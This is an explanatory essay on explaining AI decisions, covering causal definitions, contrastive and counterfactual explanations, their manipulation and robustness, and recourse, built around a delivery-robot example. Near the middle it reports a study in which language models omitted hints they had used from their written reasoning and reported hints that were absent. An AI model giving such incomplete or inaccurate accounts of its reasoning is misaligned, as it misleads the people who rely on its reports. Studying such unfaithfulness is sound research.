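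The texts also contain false details. When a passage mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the verbaliser may name a king who doesn't appear in it. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Researchers therefore treat the texts as leads. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the texts suggested that the model had taken the writer for a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced vodka with champagne. Researchers eventually followed this lead to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in other languages.

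Anthropic used these texts in its pre-release safety audit of Opus 4.6. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to mainly seek a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. By December 2026 it had moved towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because the company increasingly has to find out why a model misbehaved, and partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes tools that inspect their internal activity directly more urgent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding networks neuron by neuron.

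### What the robot can tell its teammate

The clinic worker needs to know only one variable and its effect on the route, not a complete account of the robot's network, which may be out of reach. An engineer can look for a simple mapping for "slippery" beforehand, test it by swaps on unfamiliar bridges, and build the resulting formula into the robot. The robot then only has to read off a value on the wet morning. To test that morning's decision, the software can replace the value with one from a dry bridge, leave the rest of the state unchanged, and check whether the route changes. If it does, that is good evidence for "I would have crossed if I had judged the bridge less slippery." The engineer has to repeat the tests whenever she retrains the network, because training can move or remove the variable.

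A successful swap shows what the internal state does, but calling that state "slippery" requires separate evidence. If every slippery bridge in the test pictures was also shiny, the state might track shine instead, and swaps between wet and dry bridges would succeed in both cases. If it does track shine, and someone varnishes the planks so that they are shiny but still have good grip, the clinic worker would expect the robot to cross, but it would take the long road. The engineer can separate the two concepts by testing pictures of a varnished bridge that is shiny but not slippery and a frosted one that is slippery but not shiny.

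If the only evidence is a text translated from the network's activity, the robot should claim less. It could say "Something about the bridge's surface seems to have affected the route," because the translation usually gets the theme right. It should not say "There was moss on the third plank," because the method invents details like this, and the clinic worker might send someone to remove moss that may not be there.

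## Which causes make an explanation, and for whom

A decision has many causes, but an explanation mentions only one or two. The robot took the long road because it rained, but also because the clinic had ordered insulin, a technician had charged the battery and an engineer had set the limit on the risk score at 1. To explain the route, the robot's software needs a test for actual causes, which are the events that brought about this outcome that morning. It then needs a way to choose among the causes that pass.

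Courts use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Rain passes this test on the morning when the score was 1.6, because the robot would have crossed if it had been dry. But the test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a child runs onto the long road, the robot's camera and laser scanner both signal it to brake, and it stops. Either signal alone would have stopped it, so neither is a but-for cause, although the robot obviously stopped because of its sensors.

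### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles such cases, and they revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made it simpler and stricter. In this modified form, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both happened.
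- AC2: There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept the values they actually had.
- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause.

X can be one variable or several that change together. In symbols, AC2 requires that

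(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

where M is the causal model, u the background factors, w* the actual values of W, and φ the outcome. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so every single but-for cause qualifies.

In the case of the child on the road, removing only the camera's signal leaves the robot stopped, whether or not we hold the scanner's signal fixed. The camera's signal is therefore not a cause by itself, and neither is the scanner's. Removing both signals lets the robot drive on, and no smaller change does, so the pair is the cause and each signal is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people usually call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition.

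If the software instead required both signals before braking, each would be a but-for cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each signal is a cause in either design, because those versions also allow W to take values it didn't actually have. The modified version distinguishes the two designs, which matters to an engineer who wants to know whether the robot would still stop without its camera.

Now suppose that the scanner is only a backup, which fires if the camera misses something. The camera fires, the scanner stays silent and the robot stops. The camera's signal fails the but-for test again, because the scanner would have fired without it. But the scanner did stay silent, so AC2 lets us hold it silent. With the scanner silent and the camera's signal removed, the robot drives on, so the camera's signal is a cause by itself. Having the backup installed is not a cause. If we remove it,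 the camera still stops the robot, and holding other facts fixed doesn't change that.

Philosophers' usual example of pre-emption is Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle wouldn't have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as the cause.

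What counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model contains. Suppose the log of the robot with two equal sensors records whether it stopped on the camera alone, the scanner alone or both. If these are variables in the model, we can hold "scanner alone" at its actual value, "no". Removing the camera's signal then leaves nothing to stop the robot, so that signal becomes a cause by itself. Halpern considers this reasonable, since a model with those variables suits someone who cares how the stop came about. But it means that engineers who choose the model's variables also partly decide what the robot can cite as a cause.

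### Cost and rival definitions

Finding the right set W can take a long time, because 30 other variables can form more than a billion sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed W and x′, but no known method finds them quickly in every large model. Causes made up of several variables are harder still, because the computer must also rule out smaller causes. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms with adjustable precision. A robot whose explanations use a dozen variables can try every set, because there are only a few thousand. Searching through every neuron in its network would be hopeless, which is another reason to look for a small high-level model first.

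Researchers also disagree about how to define an actual cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes two decades of proposed definitions, counterexamples and new definitions, and notes that some authors now argue for several notions of actual cause instead of one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, and settles for showing that it is useful.

In one troublesome case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote, perhaps because he wants the bodyguard to look good. The man survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, he dies, so the antidote is a cause of his survival under all three versions of the definition. Intuitively, it is not a cause, because it only cancelled a danger that it had brought about.

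*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives an example in which Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code he doesn't know. He runs away and the bomb explodes. By the Halpern-Pearl definition, running away caused the explosion, because he could have stayed and entered the right code. Halpern and Pass suggest asking what Bob would have entered if he had stayed. This gives a better answer here but a worse one for a one-digit code, since he could have tried all ten digits. A robot that used the Halpern-Pearl definition carelessly could blame its teammate for not doing something she couldn't have known how to do.

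A common fix is to add information about what is normal, which someone has to give the robot. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that a causal model's equations alone can't settle what caused what. With normality added, we ignore alternatives that are stranger than what really happened. For example, if an assassin poisoned the coffee only because someone had put an antidote in it, we ignore the alternative in which he poisons it without the antidote.

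Other researchers build on sufficiency. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes work by Beckers that defines a cause as a necessary member of a set of events sufficient for the outcome. By that test, when the camera and the scanner both fire, each is a cause, because either signal alone is enough.

The robot can often avoid the dispute by saying, "Both sensors fired, and either would have stopped me." This is true whichever definition of a cause is right, and it is more useful to an engineer than being told which signal was the cause.

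### What the listener already knows

Information about a cause explains something only to a person who doesn't already have it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, borrow an example about a Mr. Johansson, who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing and has lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer but not where he worked needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer.

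Their definition represents a listener's knowledge as the set of situations that she considers possible. In the current version, which Halpern and Pass restate, a fact explains an outcome to her if:

- making it true would produce the outcome in every situation she considers possible
- in every such situation where the fact and the outcome both hold, at least some part of the fact belongs to a cause of the outcome
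- it contains nothing superfluous
- she considers it possible that the fact and the outcome both hold

The explanation is trivial unless she also considers it possible that the outcome happened without the fact.

Suppose a technician in another town and the clinic worker both hear that the robot took the long road. The technician knows the robot's equations but not the weather, while the clinic worker has been standing in the rain but doesn't know the equations. For simplicity, suppose also that the cargo weighs either 50 or 60 kg and that the leftover factor U is the wind, which adds 0.1 to the score on windy mornings and subtracts 0.1 on calm ones.

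| Situation | Route | Does the technician consider it possible? | Is rain a cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, calm | long road | yes | yes |
| Rain, windy | long road | yes | no |
| Dry, windy | long road | yes | no rain |
| Dry, calm | bridge | no | no rain |

"It rained" is news to the technician, and rain would lead to the long road in all three situations she considers possible. But on a wet and windy morning, rain isn't a cause, because the robot would have taken the long road in dry weather too. It isn't part of a cause either, because the wind is a background factor here, and the definition doesn't let causes include background factors. Halpern and Pearl call a statement like this a partial explanation. They measure its goodness by the probability that the stated fact is a cause, given that it is true. Four out of five mornings are calm, so the goodness of "it rained" is 0.8.

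If the engineers gave wind its own variable, rain and wind together would be the cause on wet and windy mornings, just as the two sensors were when both fired. Rain would then always be at least part of a cause, and "it rained" would become a complete explanation. Halpern and Pearl warn that adding a name to a model can create an explanation where there was none. They compare this to people invoking gods to explain the inexplicable. A robot that attributes its odd detours to "environmental risk" may be explaining just as little to its teammate.

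A fact can also predict the route perfectly without explaining it. A 60 kg load always means the long road, but it doesn't explain the detour, because the route would have been the same with a lighter load in the same rain. Halpern and Pearl make the same point about a falling barometer, which predicts rain but doesn't explain it.

The clinic worker already knows that it rained, but not how the rain affected the route. Halpern and Pearl let an explanation include part of the causal model, so the robot could tell her that it avoids the bridge when the bridge's risk score is above 1, and that rain raises the score. To choose between this answer and "it rained", the robot's software needs some way to estimate what each listener knows.

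### Why the long road rather than the bridge?

What someone wants to know also depends on what she expected. The bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. A contrastive explanation answers "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, called the foil, is the alternative the questioner has in mind.

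The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's failure to happen. Miller turns this difference condition into a definition for causal models. The answer consists of two sets of values for the same variables, one actual and one imagined. The actual values must be at least part of a cause of P, and the imagined values must be at least part of a cause of Q in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. Every variable must differ between the two sets, and the answer must include all such differences. To turn these causes into an explanation, Miller keeps only what the listener doesn't already know.

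In Miller's example, a program that classifies pictures of small creatures labels one a bee. The creature's six legs and five eyes help cause that label, but a fly has them too. Someone who asks "Why a bee rather than a fly?" should hear that the creature has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly has no stinger and only two.

For the robot, a few more of the morning's causes show how the condition works:

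| Cause of taking the long road | What the bridge would have required | Does it belong in the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinic ordered insulin | the same | no |
| The battery was charged | the same | no |
| It rained | dry weather | yes |
| The risk score was 1.6 | a score of 1 or less | yes |

If the clinic worker had asked why the robot took the long road rather than staying at the depot, the right answer would have been the order for insulin. The weather would have been irrelevant, because rain only affected which road the robot took.

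Some philosophers have doubted that contrastive questions need their own theory. Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that a full answer would then have to explain both P and the absence of Q, which is far more than the questioner wants. Miller supports Lipton with the example of a bee. Someone who has counted only its wings can't give all the causes of its being labelled a bee, but can correctly explain why it was labelled a bee rather than a fly by saying that it has four wings and a fly has two. This makes contrastive answers attractive for machines, which may have many causes to report.

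Miller treats "Why the long road today but the bridge yesterday?" as a different kind of question because it compares two things that both happened. The robot can check yesterday's log instead of imagining an alternative. The answer may be that yesterday was dry. But if it rained on both days and an engineer lowered the limit on the score overnight, the answer is the software change, since Miller's general definition allows an answer to include a changed equation.

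When the foil is impossible, Miller suggests saying so instead of looking for a difference. For example, if the bridge collapsed last month, the robot could not have crossed it in any weather.

### How people choose causes

Rain and the score both pass the difference condition, so the robot must still choose which to mention. People make such choices constantly, and not at random. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws on more than 250 publications in philosophy and the social sciences to describe how. Even a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident contained over 20 events and 30 causes, and people mention only a few of them.

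People favour abnormal causes when they explain an event. When asked why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, they find faulty seals a better answer than oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both. Oxygen is present at every launch, but most shuttles don't have faulty seals. Kahneman and Tversky gave people a story about a man who died when a truck hit his car, and asked them to complete an "if only" sentence that undid the accident. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left work early. People tended to change the unusual detail in the version they read. If they imagined the accident from the point of view of the truck driver's family, they more often changed something the truck driver had done.

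People also favour deliberate acts. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, a Mr. Bianchi came home too late to save his wife because traffic and other mishaps had delayed him and he had stopped at a bar. When people imagined how things could have gone differently, they overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence of delays. In another experiment, a car crashed on an icy road. People rated the ice as the best explanation when someone had sprayed the road on purpose, a weaker one when someone had spilled water by mistake, and the weakest when a storm had caused it.

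Causal models can capture part of this. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of a cause as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause would change the outcome. Rain on the calm morning scores 1, and each of the two sensors that fired together scores 1/2. Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the formula on teams of players who counted triangles and won or lost together. It predicted how much responsibility people assigned to each player more accurately than a simple counterfactual test did.

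The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers in conversation tell the truth, say as much as is needed and no more, stay relevant and speak clearly. The psychologist Denis Hilton applied these rules to explanation and concluded that speakers should leave out causes the listener already knows. This is close to Halpern and Pearl's requirement that an explanation be new to the listener. Hilton's rule also explains why mentioning the oxygen is useless, even though it is certainly a cause of the explosion.

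These findings favour having the robot mention the rain rather than the charged battery. They also help it choose a foil when the clinic worker asks only "Why the long road?" Miller suggests using the normal case, which for this robot is taking the bridge.

But the findings describe which explanations people prefer, and people can prefer a false one. In Lombrozo's experiments, participants explaining a patient's symptoms tended to choose a single disease over a combination of diseases, even when the figures they were given made the combination more likely. They switched only when it was much more likely. The preference for deliberate acts carries a similar risk. If the river rose because an operator opened a dam, the clinic worker may readily accept the operator's act as the reason for the robot's detour, even if the robot's flood detector was broken and would have reported a flood anyway.

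### True explanations that mislead

"I took the long road because it rained" can be true and still mislead the clinic worker. She may conclude that the robot will cross whenever the weather is dry, but it also takes the long road on one dry morning in five, when wind raises the score to 1.1. The robot never said that rain was the only reason, but people often infer more than a sentence states. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) argues that clear explanations can mislead because users extend them to cases they don't cover.

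Leaving causes out of an explanation can do more damage than getting some of them wrong. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a program that recommended songs. Its explanations varied in soundness (how correct they were) and completeness (how many of the causes they named). Explanations with both qualities gave people the best mental models but took the most effort. Complete but partly incorrect explanations improved people's mental models more than correct but incomplete ones did, though they reduced trust. People liked the correct but incomplete ones least and asked for more clarification. The result is a good reason to worry about gaps in a robot's explanations, but not to tolerate errors in them, because a mistake about a song does little harm.

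*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) argues that no explanation can be both understandable to people and completely faithful to an AI system that performs well in a complex environment. It recommends explaining the parts of the system's behaviour that matter for its use. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in explanations of a refused loan, where a short explanation may leave out what the applicant expected to hear and a thorough one may overwhelm her.

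Leaving out a cause can also hide a fault. If the flood detector reports a flood whenever its lens is wet, "because it rained" is true and sounds sensible, but it doesn't reveal that the wet lens triggered the report. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that convincing but poorly chosen explanations can lead people to follow bad advice from a machine.

Language models omit important causes too. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) placed hints in questions and ran more than 9,000 tests on 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints in their written reasoning, but when asked directly, they said they had noticed them. When instructed to report hints, the models did so, but they also reported hints that weren't there and gave less accurate answers. Those false reports are also a reason for caution about the direct answers, since a model may say yes to a leading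 question whether or not it used the hint.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites evidence that people can misread even highly comprehensible explanations, so asking them whether an explanation was clear won't reveal whether they misunderstood it. It is better to ask the clinic worker what she thinks the explanation implies, for instance whether the robot would cross on a dry, windy morning. If she says yes, the robot needs to add to its explanation. The work on complementary explanations proposes finding such gaps in advance and pairing each explanation with a second one that fills them.

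The robot should choose what to add based on what she is about to do. If she is planning deliveries for the dry season, it should tell her that wind alone can make it take the longer route. If she only wants to know why this morning's insulin is late, mentioning the rain is enough.

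## Explaining one decision by the smallest change that would reverse it

One way to choose among the many causes of a decision is to find the smallest change to the input that would have reversed it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses someone a loan that it would have approved if she had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. Telling her this can help her understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and the lender doesn't have to reveal how its software works.

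We can check whether a change to the input would reverse a decision by rerunning the software with that change, so most objections to the method concern whether its explanations are useful rather than whether they are true of the software.

On the wet morning, the cargo weighed 60 kg and the risk score was 1.6. With the same rain reading, a 30 kg load would have lowered the score to 1 and sent the robot over the bridge. With a dry reading, a 55 kg load would have been light enough. Both answers consider changes only to the software's inputs. Actual dry weather would also have made the cargo lighter.

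### Searching for the nearest input

Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the actual input and x′ is a candidate to replace it.
- f(x′) is the software's output for the candidate. The software itself stays the same throughout.
- y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term grows as the candidate's output moves away from it.
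- d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual input and the candidate.
- λ sets how heavily missing the target counts compared with distance.

They solve for x′, raise λ and solve again, until the output is close enough to the target. For the robot, f is the risk score and y′ is 1. If the rain reading stays the same and every 5 kg counts as one unit of distance, the search goes like this:

| λ | Load | Score |
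| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 55 kg | 1.5 |
| 100 | 32.5 kg | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 30.25 kg | 1.005 |

The search brings the load close to 30 kg but not quite down to it, so the robot would still take the long road. Engineers therefore have to aim slightly below the limit, or at least rerun the software on the result to check that the decision changes. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would have given several women a diabetes risk score of 0.5, but their search stopped at 0.51.

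Kilograms and rain readings have no common unit, so the distance measure has to convert them. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by its median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of an input is the median distance of its recorded values from their median. Half the loads in the robot's logs weigh 50 kg and half weigh 60 kg, so the median is 55 kg and the MAD is 5 kg. The rain reading is 0 or 1 equally often, so its MAD is 0.5. Dividing by the MAD makes a change of a given size count for less when the input varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences rather than their squares favours answers that change only a few inputs, and such answers are easier to explain to people.

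To find x′, they use ADAM, a standard routine for training neural networks that follows the slope of a formula downhill. It can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other dips can supply alternative explanations.

### Several true answers

A decision usually has many counterfactual explanations, and this multiplicity means that something other than truth has to determine which one a person hears. In the robot's case, the distance measure decides:

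| Distance measure | 30 kg, rain reading | 55 kg, dry reading | Nearest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAD, with a load MAD of 5 kg | 30/5 = 6 | 5/5 + 1/0.5 = 3 | 55 kg, dry reading |
| MAD, with a load MAD of 20 kg | 30/20 = 1.5 | 5/20 + 1/0.5 = 2.25 | 30 kg, rain reading |
| Number of inputs changed | 1 | 2 | 30 kg, rain reading |

The software, the morning and the decision are the same in every row. A robot that had carried more varied loads in the past would give its teammate a different explanation of the same detour. In a drier region where it rained on fewer than half of the mornings, the MAD of the rain reading would be 0, so the formula would fail and engineers would have to choose a scale for the reading themselves.

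Wachter and colleagues found equally large differences with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They asked what would have given an average prediction to a student with a previous grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39. With the ordinary squared distance, the grade average changed to 1.5 and the exam score to 38.4. With the MAD distance, the exam score changed to 34 and the grade average stayed the same.

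In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that such scales are arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different explanations for reasons unrelated to her.

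One solution is to offer several different explanations, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, and let the person pick. Barocas and colleagues point out that enough of them would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. The robot's owner has much less reason to hide the route rule from the clinic worker, so the main limit is how much she has time to hear, and both answers would fit in two sentences.

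### Impossible and implausible changes

Unless constrained, the search treats every input as a number that can take any value. With a load MAD of 5 kg, an unconstrained search would keep the 60 kg load and return a rain reading of −0.2 instead of either of the robot's two answers, which brings the score to exactly 1 at a distance of only 2.4. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with race, which their data recorded as 0 or 1 but for which the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4.

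When an input can take only certain values, some researchers run the search for the smallest change once for each value and keep the result closest to the original case. They also keep numerical inputs within the range found in the data. Other researchers exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

An answer can meet all these limits and still describe a very odd case. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues propose a test of plausibility in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019). They measure the distance from the imagined case to the nearest real case that the model correctly puts in the desired class. They divide this by the distance from that real case to its nearest neighbour in the class. A result near 1 means the imagined case fits in with the real ones. In an example with flower measurements, one method's explanation scored 0.82 and another's 12.98.

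Images need particular care because a change too small for people to see can make a neural network label a picture completely differently, and searching for such changes is nearly the same as searching for counterfactual explanations. "I would have crossed if these pixels had been slightly bluer" might be true of the robot's camera system, but the clinic worker couldn't use it. Wachter and colleagues warn that the imagined input has to be possible as well as close to the real one. In 2017 they thought the method needed more research before anyone could rely on it for images.

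### Answers with no data behind them

A model gives an output for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Its outputs for such inputs can form small pockets, such as a patch of approvals surrounded by refusals and containing no real approved applicant. A search for the nearest approval may land in one of these pockets.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the model's decision changing along the way. To look for pockets of unjustified counterfactuals around a case, they sample random points near it, keep those that get the other decision, and link points that lie close together. A group of linked points is a pocket if none of them links to a correctly classified training example.

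The researchers tested this on small datasets, including house prices and reoffending. Depending on the data and the type of model, between 29% and 81% of cases had such pockets nearby. The pockets were often tiny, holding on average between 0.05% and 27% of the nearby points with the other decision. The researchers then tried three explanation methods on the riskier cases, where pockets held at least a quarter of those points. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting explanations were justified, meaning they were backed by data. On the housing and reoffending data, the figure was never below 84%.

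A model that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a limit, as the robot's score equation does, can't have pockets, because all the inputs on one side of the limit form a single connected region. For other models, Laugel and colleagues suggest using the training data during the search, but people outside the company often have no access to it.

A counterfactual explanation is still true of the model when it describes a case unlike any seen before. Knowing that a diagnosis would change for a kind of patient nobody has ever seen is of little use to a doctor, but it might help an engineer find where the model's predictions have no basis in the data.

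### Tampering and retraining

People in nearly the same position normally expect nearly the same explanation. Laugel and colleagues warn against making this a strict requirement, because an explainer could meet it by giving everybody the same wrong explanation. Two similar cases can also correctly receive very different explanations if they lie near different parts of the model's decision boundary.

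Large differences between the explanations for nearly identical inputs can be a sign of manipulation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest owner can build a model that seems to require equally large changes from two groups, although slightly altering one group's data leads the search to a much smaller change. In tests on loan and crime data, this change was between about one-twentieth and one-half the size of the original. The manipulation works because many methods search by gradient descent from the actual input and stop at the first local minimum. The change they report does reverse the decision, but it may be far larger than the smallest change that would.

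Slack and colleagues suggest three defences:

- Start the search from a randomly shifted point. This cut the largest advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, though the model in that test was also less accurate (75% compared with about 81%).
- Let the search change fewer inputs, which had little effect on accuracy.
- Use a simpler model. With a quarter of the adjustable numbers, the manipulation worked much less well, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

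A different problem arises when honest owners update their models. Suppose engineers lower the robot's limit from 1 to 0.95. A 30 kg load in the rain still scores 1, so the robot will no longer cross the bridge with it. The explanation of the robot's decision on the wet morning is still true, because it describes the software that ran then, but it is no longer good advice for loading the robot.

The usual response is to recommend a change with some margin. A 25 kg load scores 0.9 and would still pass under the new limit. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) presents a method that guarantees an explanation will stay valid under any model change up to a given size. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) instead looks for inputs where the probability of the desired decision, averaged over a collection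 of plausible models, reaches a threshold the user chooses. Using a collection makes sense because randomness in training can by itself produce different models, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out.

A margin that protects against one kind of change may not protect against another. If retraining raises the weight of rain in the robot's score from 0.5 to 0.7, the 25 kg load scores 1.1 and the robot takes the long road. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four datasets and eight kinds of model change. The methods' ranking depended on the kind of change, and guarantees for small shifts in a model's numbers were of little use in predicting what would happen after retraining. The study also warns against interpreting a robustness score without checking how many cases the method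 covers and how large its recommended changes are.

The remaining option is to treat the explanation as a promise. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that a lender should have to honour its explanation, so that an applicant who makes the stated change gets the loan even if the lender has since updated its model. A robot's owner could hardly promise the same, because the update might be meant to keep the robot off an unsafe bridge.

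### What people can change

Barocas and colleagues question the assumption that each change to an input corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who needs a higher income could find a better-paid job, but changing jobs would reset her time with her employer, which the model may also use. If she waits for a raise instead, her time in the job grows along with her income, and she may qualify with a smaller increase in income than the one given in the explanation.

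Moving in the recommended direction doesn't always help. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so someone who stays too long could end up worse off. Some decisions also have more than two possible outcomes. An explanation of how to get a loan may describe one at a high interest rate, when the applicant wants only a low-interest loan and would need to make quite different changes to get it. The lender chooses which loan to explain, and might choose the more profitable one.

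The effort a change takes also varies from person to person, and a distance measure based on past data can't reflect that. The worker can easily cut the load to 30 kg and leave the bandages for later if the clinic urgently needs only insulin, but that change is useless to her if she needs everything. Lenders could tailor their explanations by collecting more information about people's lives, but this would invade their privacy in order to respect their autonomy, which Barocas and colleagues call a paradox. Asking the person what she can change is less intrusive, though she may not be able to list every constraint. A robot can ask its teammate one question about the cargo without learning anything private.

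An explanation that focuses on easy changes can also leave out what mattered most. United States credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, and one officially suggested way to find them is to compare the applicant with the average. By that method, the robot would cite the rain, which added 0.25 more to the score than on an average morning. The load added only 0.1 more, yet it is the only factor mentioned in the explanation that changes the fewest inputs.

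### From changed inputs to actions

Suppose the clinic worker hears that a 30 kg load would have been light enough, and asks the depot to pack 30 kg the next time it rains. The rain adds 10 kg on the way, the score comes to 1.2, and the robot takes the long road again. The depot would have to pack 20 kg, or 30 kg under a waterproof sheet. The other answer, a dry reading and 55 kg, overstates the change needed, because the full cargo weighs only 50 kg on a dry morning. If the delivery can wait for one, the depot doesn't need to remove anything.

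*Algorithmic Recourse* deals with this by searching over actions instead of inputs. It treats each action as an intervention in a causal model of the world, and looks for the cheapest one after which the software would decide differently. An input that the person doesn't act on still changes if its causes do:

new value = old value + f(new causes) − f(old causes)

Here f is that input's causal equation without its background factor, so the formula keeps the person's own circumstances fixed.

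The paper's main example has the same lending rule and saving habit as Beckers's bank. Savings count five times, so an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short of the required $225,000. The nearest approved input has $5,000 more in savings. A $10,000 raise would also be enough, because it adds $3,000 to savings and the two increases together make up the missing $25,000. The raise leads to an input further from the original, but by the paper's measure it takes about half as much effort.

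The paper proves that the best action never takes more effort than an action based on the nearest input that would reverse the decision, provided both are possible. It also proves that changing only the inputs named in an explanation generally produces the case it describes only if those inputs don't affect any others. When they do, the advice can fail. For example, if a farming team moves its rice field uphill because an explanation recommends a higher altitude, the air there will also be cooler, so the harvest may not improve.

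In an experiment with German credit data, the nearest approved input for a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 was the same man six years older. The best action, however, was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which also shortened the expected repayment period. Among 50 rejected applicants, following the nearest input took on average 39% more effort than the best action with one type of model and 65% more with another.

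These figures depend on how the researchers measured effort and on the causal equations they fitted to the data. The method also assumes no hidden common causes. Wachter and colleagues had avoided causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. They also wanted people to use explanations to check their records for errors, and changing one input at a time works well for that. The nearest input is therefore useful to a mechanic checking a sensor, while the clinic worker planning a delivery is better served by the action that takes the least effort.

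### Properties that no method can combine

Some of these problems have no complete solution, because the properties people want conflict. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, state nine such properties as axioms:

- Success: there is always at least one explanation.
- Non-Triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: all inputs with the same decision get the same explanations.
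- Feasibility: an explanation names only values that the input actually has.
- Coreness: it names only values shared by every input with that decision.
- Sceptical Validity: changing exactly the named values, to anything else, always changes the decision.
- Novelty: an explanation names only values that the input doesn't have.
- Strong Validity: every input with the named values gets a different decision.
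- Weak Validity: putting the named values into this particular input changes its decision.

They prove that a method with Success can't also have any of the following combinations for every possible classifier:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
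- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Each combination of axioms can be achieved by some method, except for these conflicts and cases where one axiom implies another. The Success axiom is part of all seven conflicts because a method that never answers trivially satisfies the other eight.

Sometimes no answer satisfies both Novelty and Strong Validity, as with the comparing box, whose lamp lights when the switch and the coin differ. When both are at 0, the lamp is off. Setting the switch to 1 lights it only if the coin stays at 0, because the lamp is also off when both are at 1. So no new value for the switch or the coin guarantees that the lamp will light regardless of what else changes.

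The axioms separate five types of counterfactual explanation:

| Type | What it claims | Does one always exist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global necessary | Every input with this decision has these values | no |
| Local necessary | Changing exactly these values of this input always changes the decision | no |
| Global sufficient | Every input with these values gets a different decision | yes |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | The same, using only values new to this input | no |
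| Local sufficient, credulous | Putting these new values into this input changes the decision | yes |

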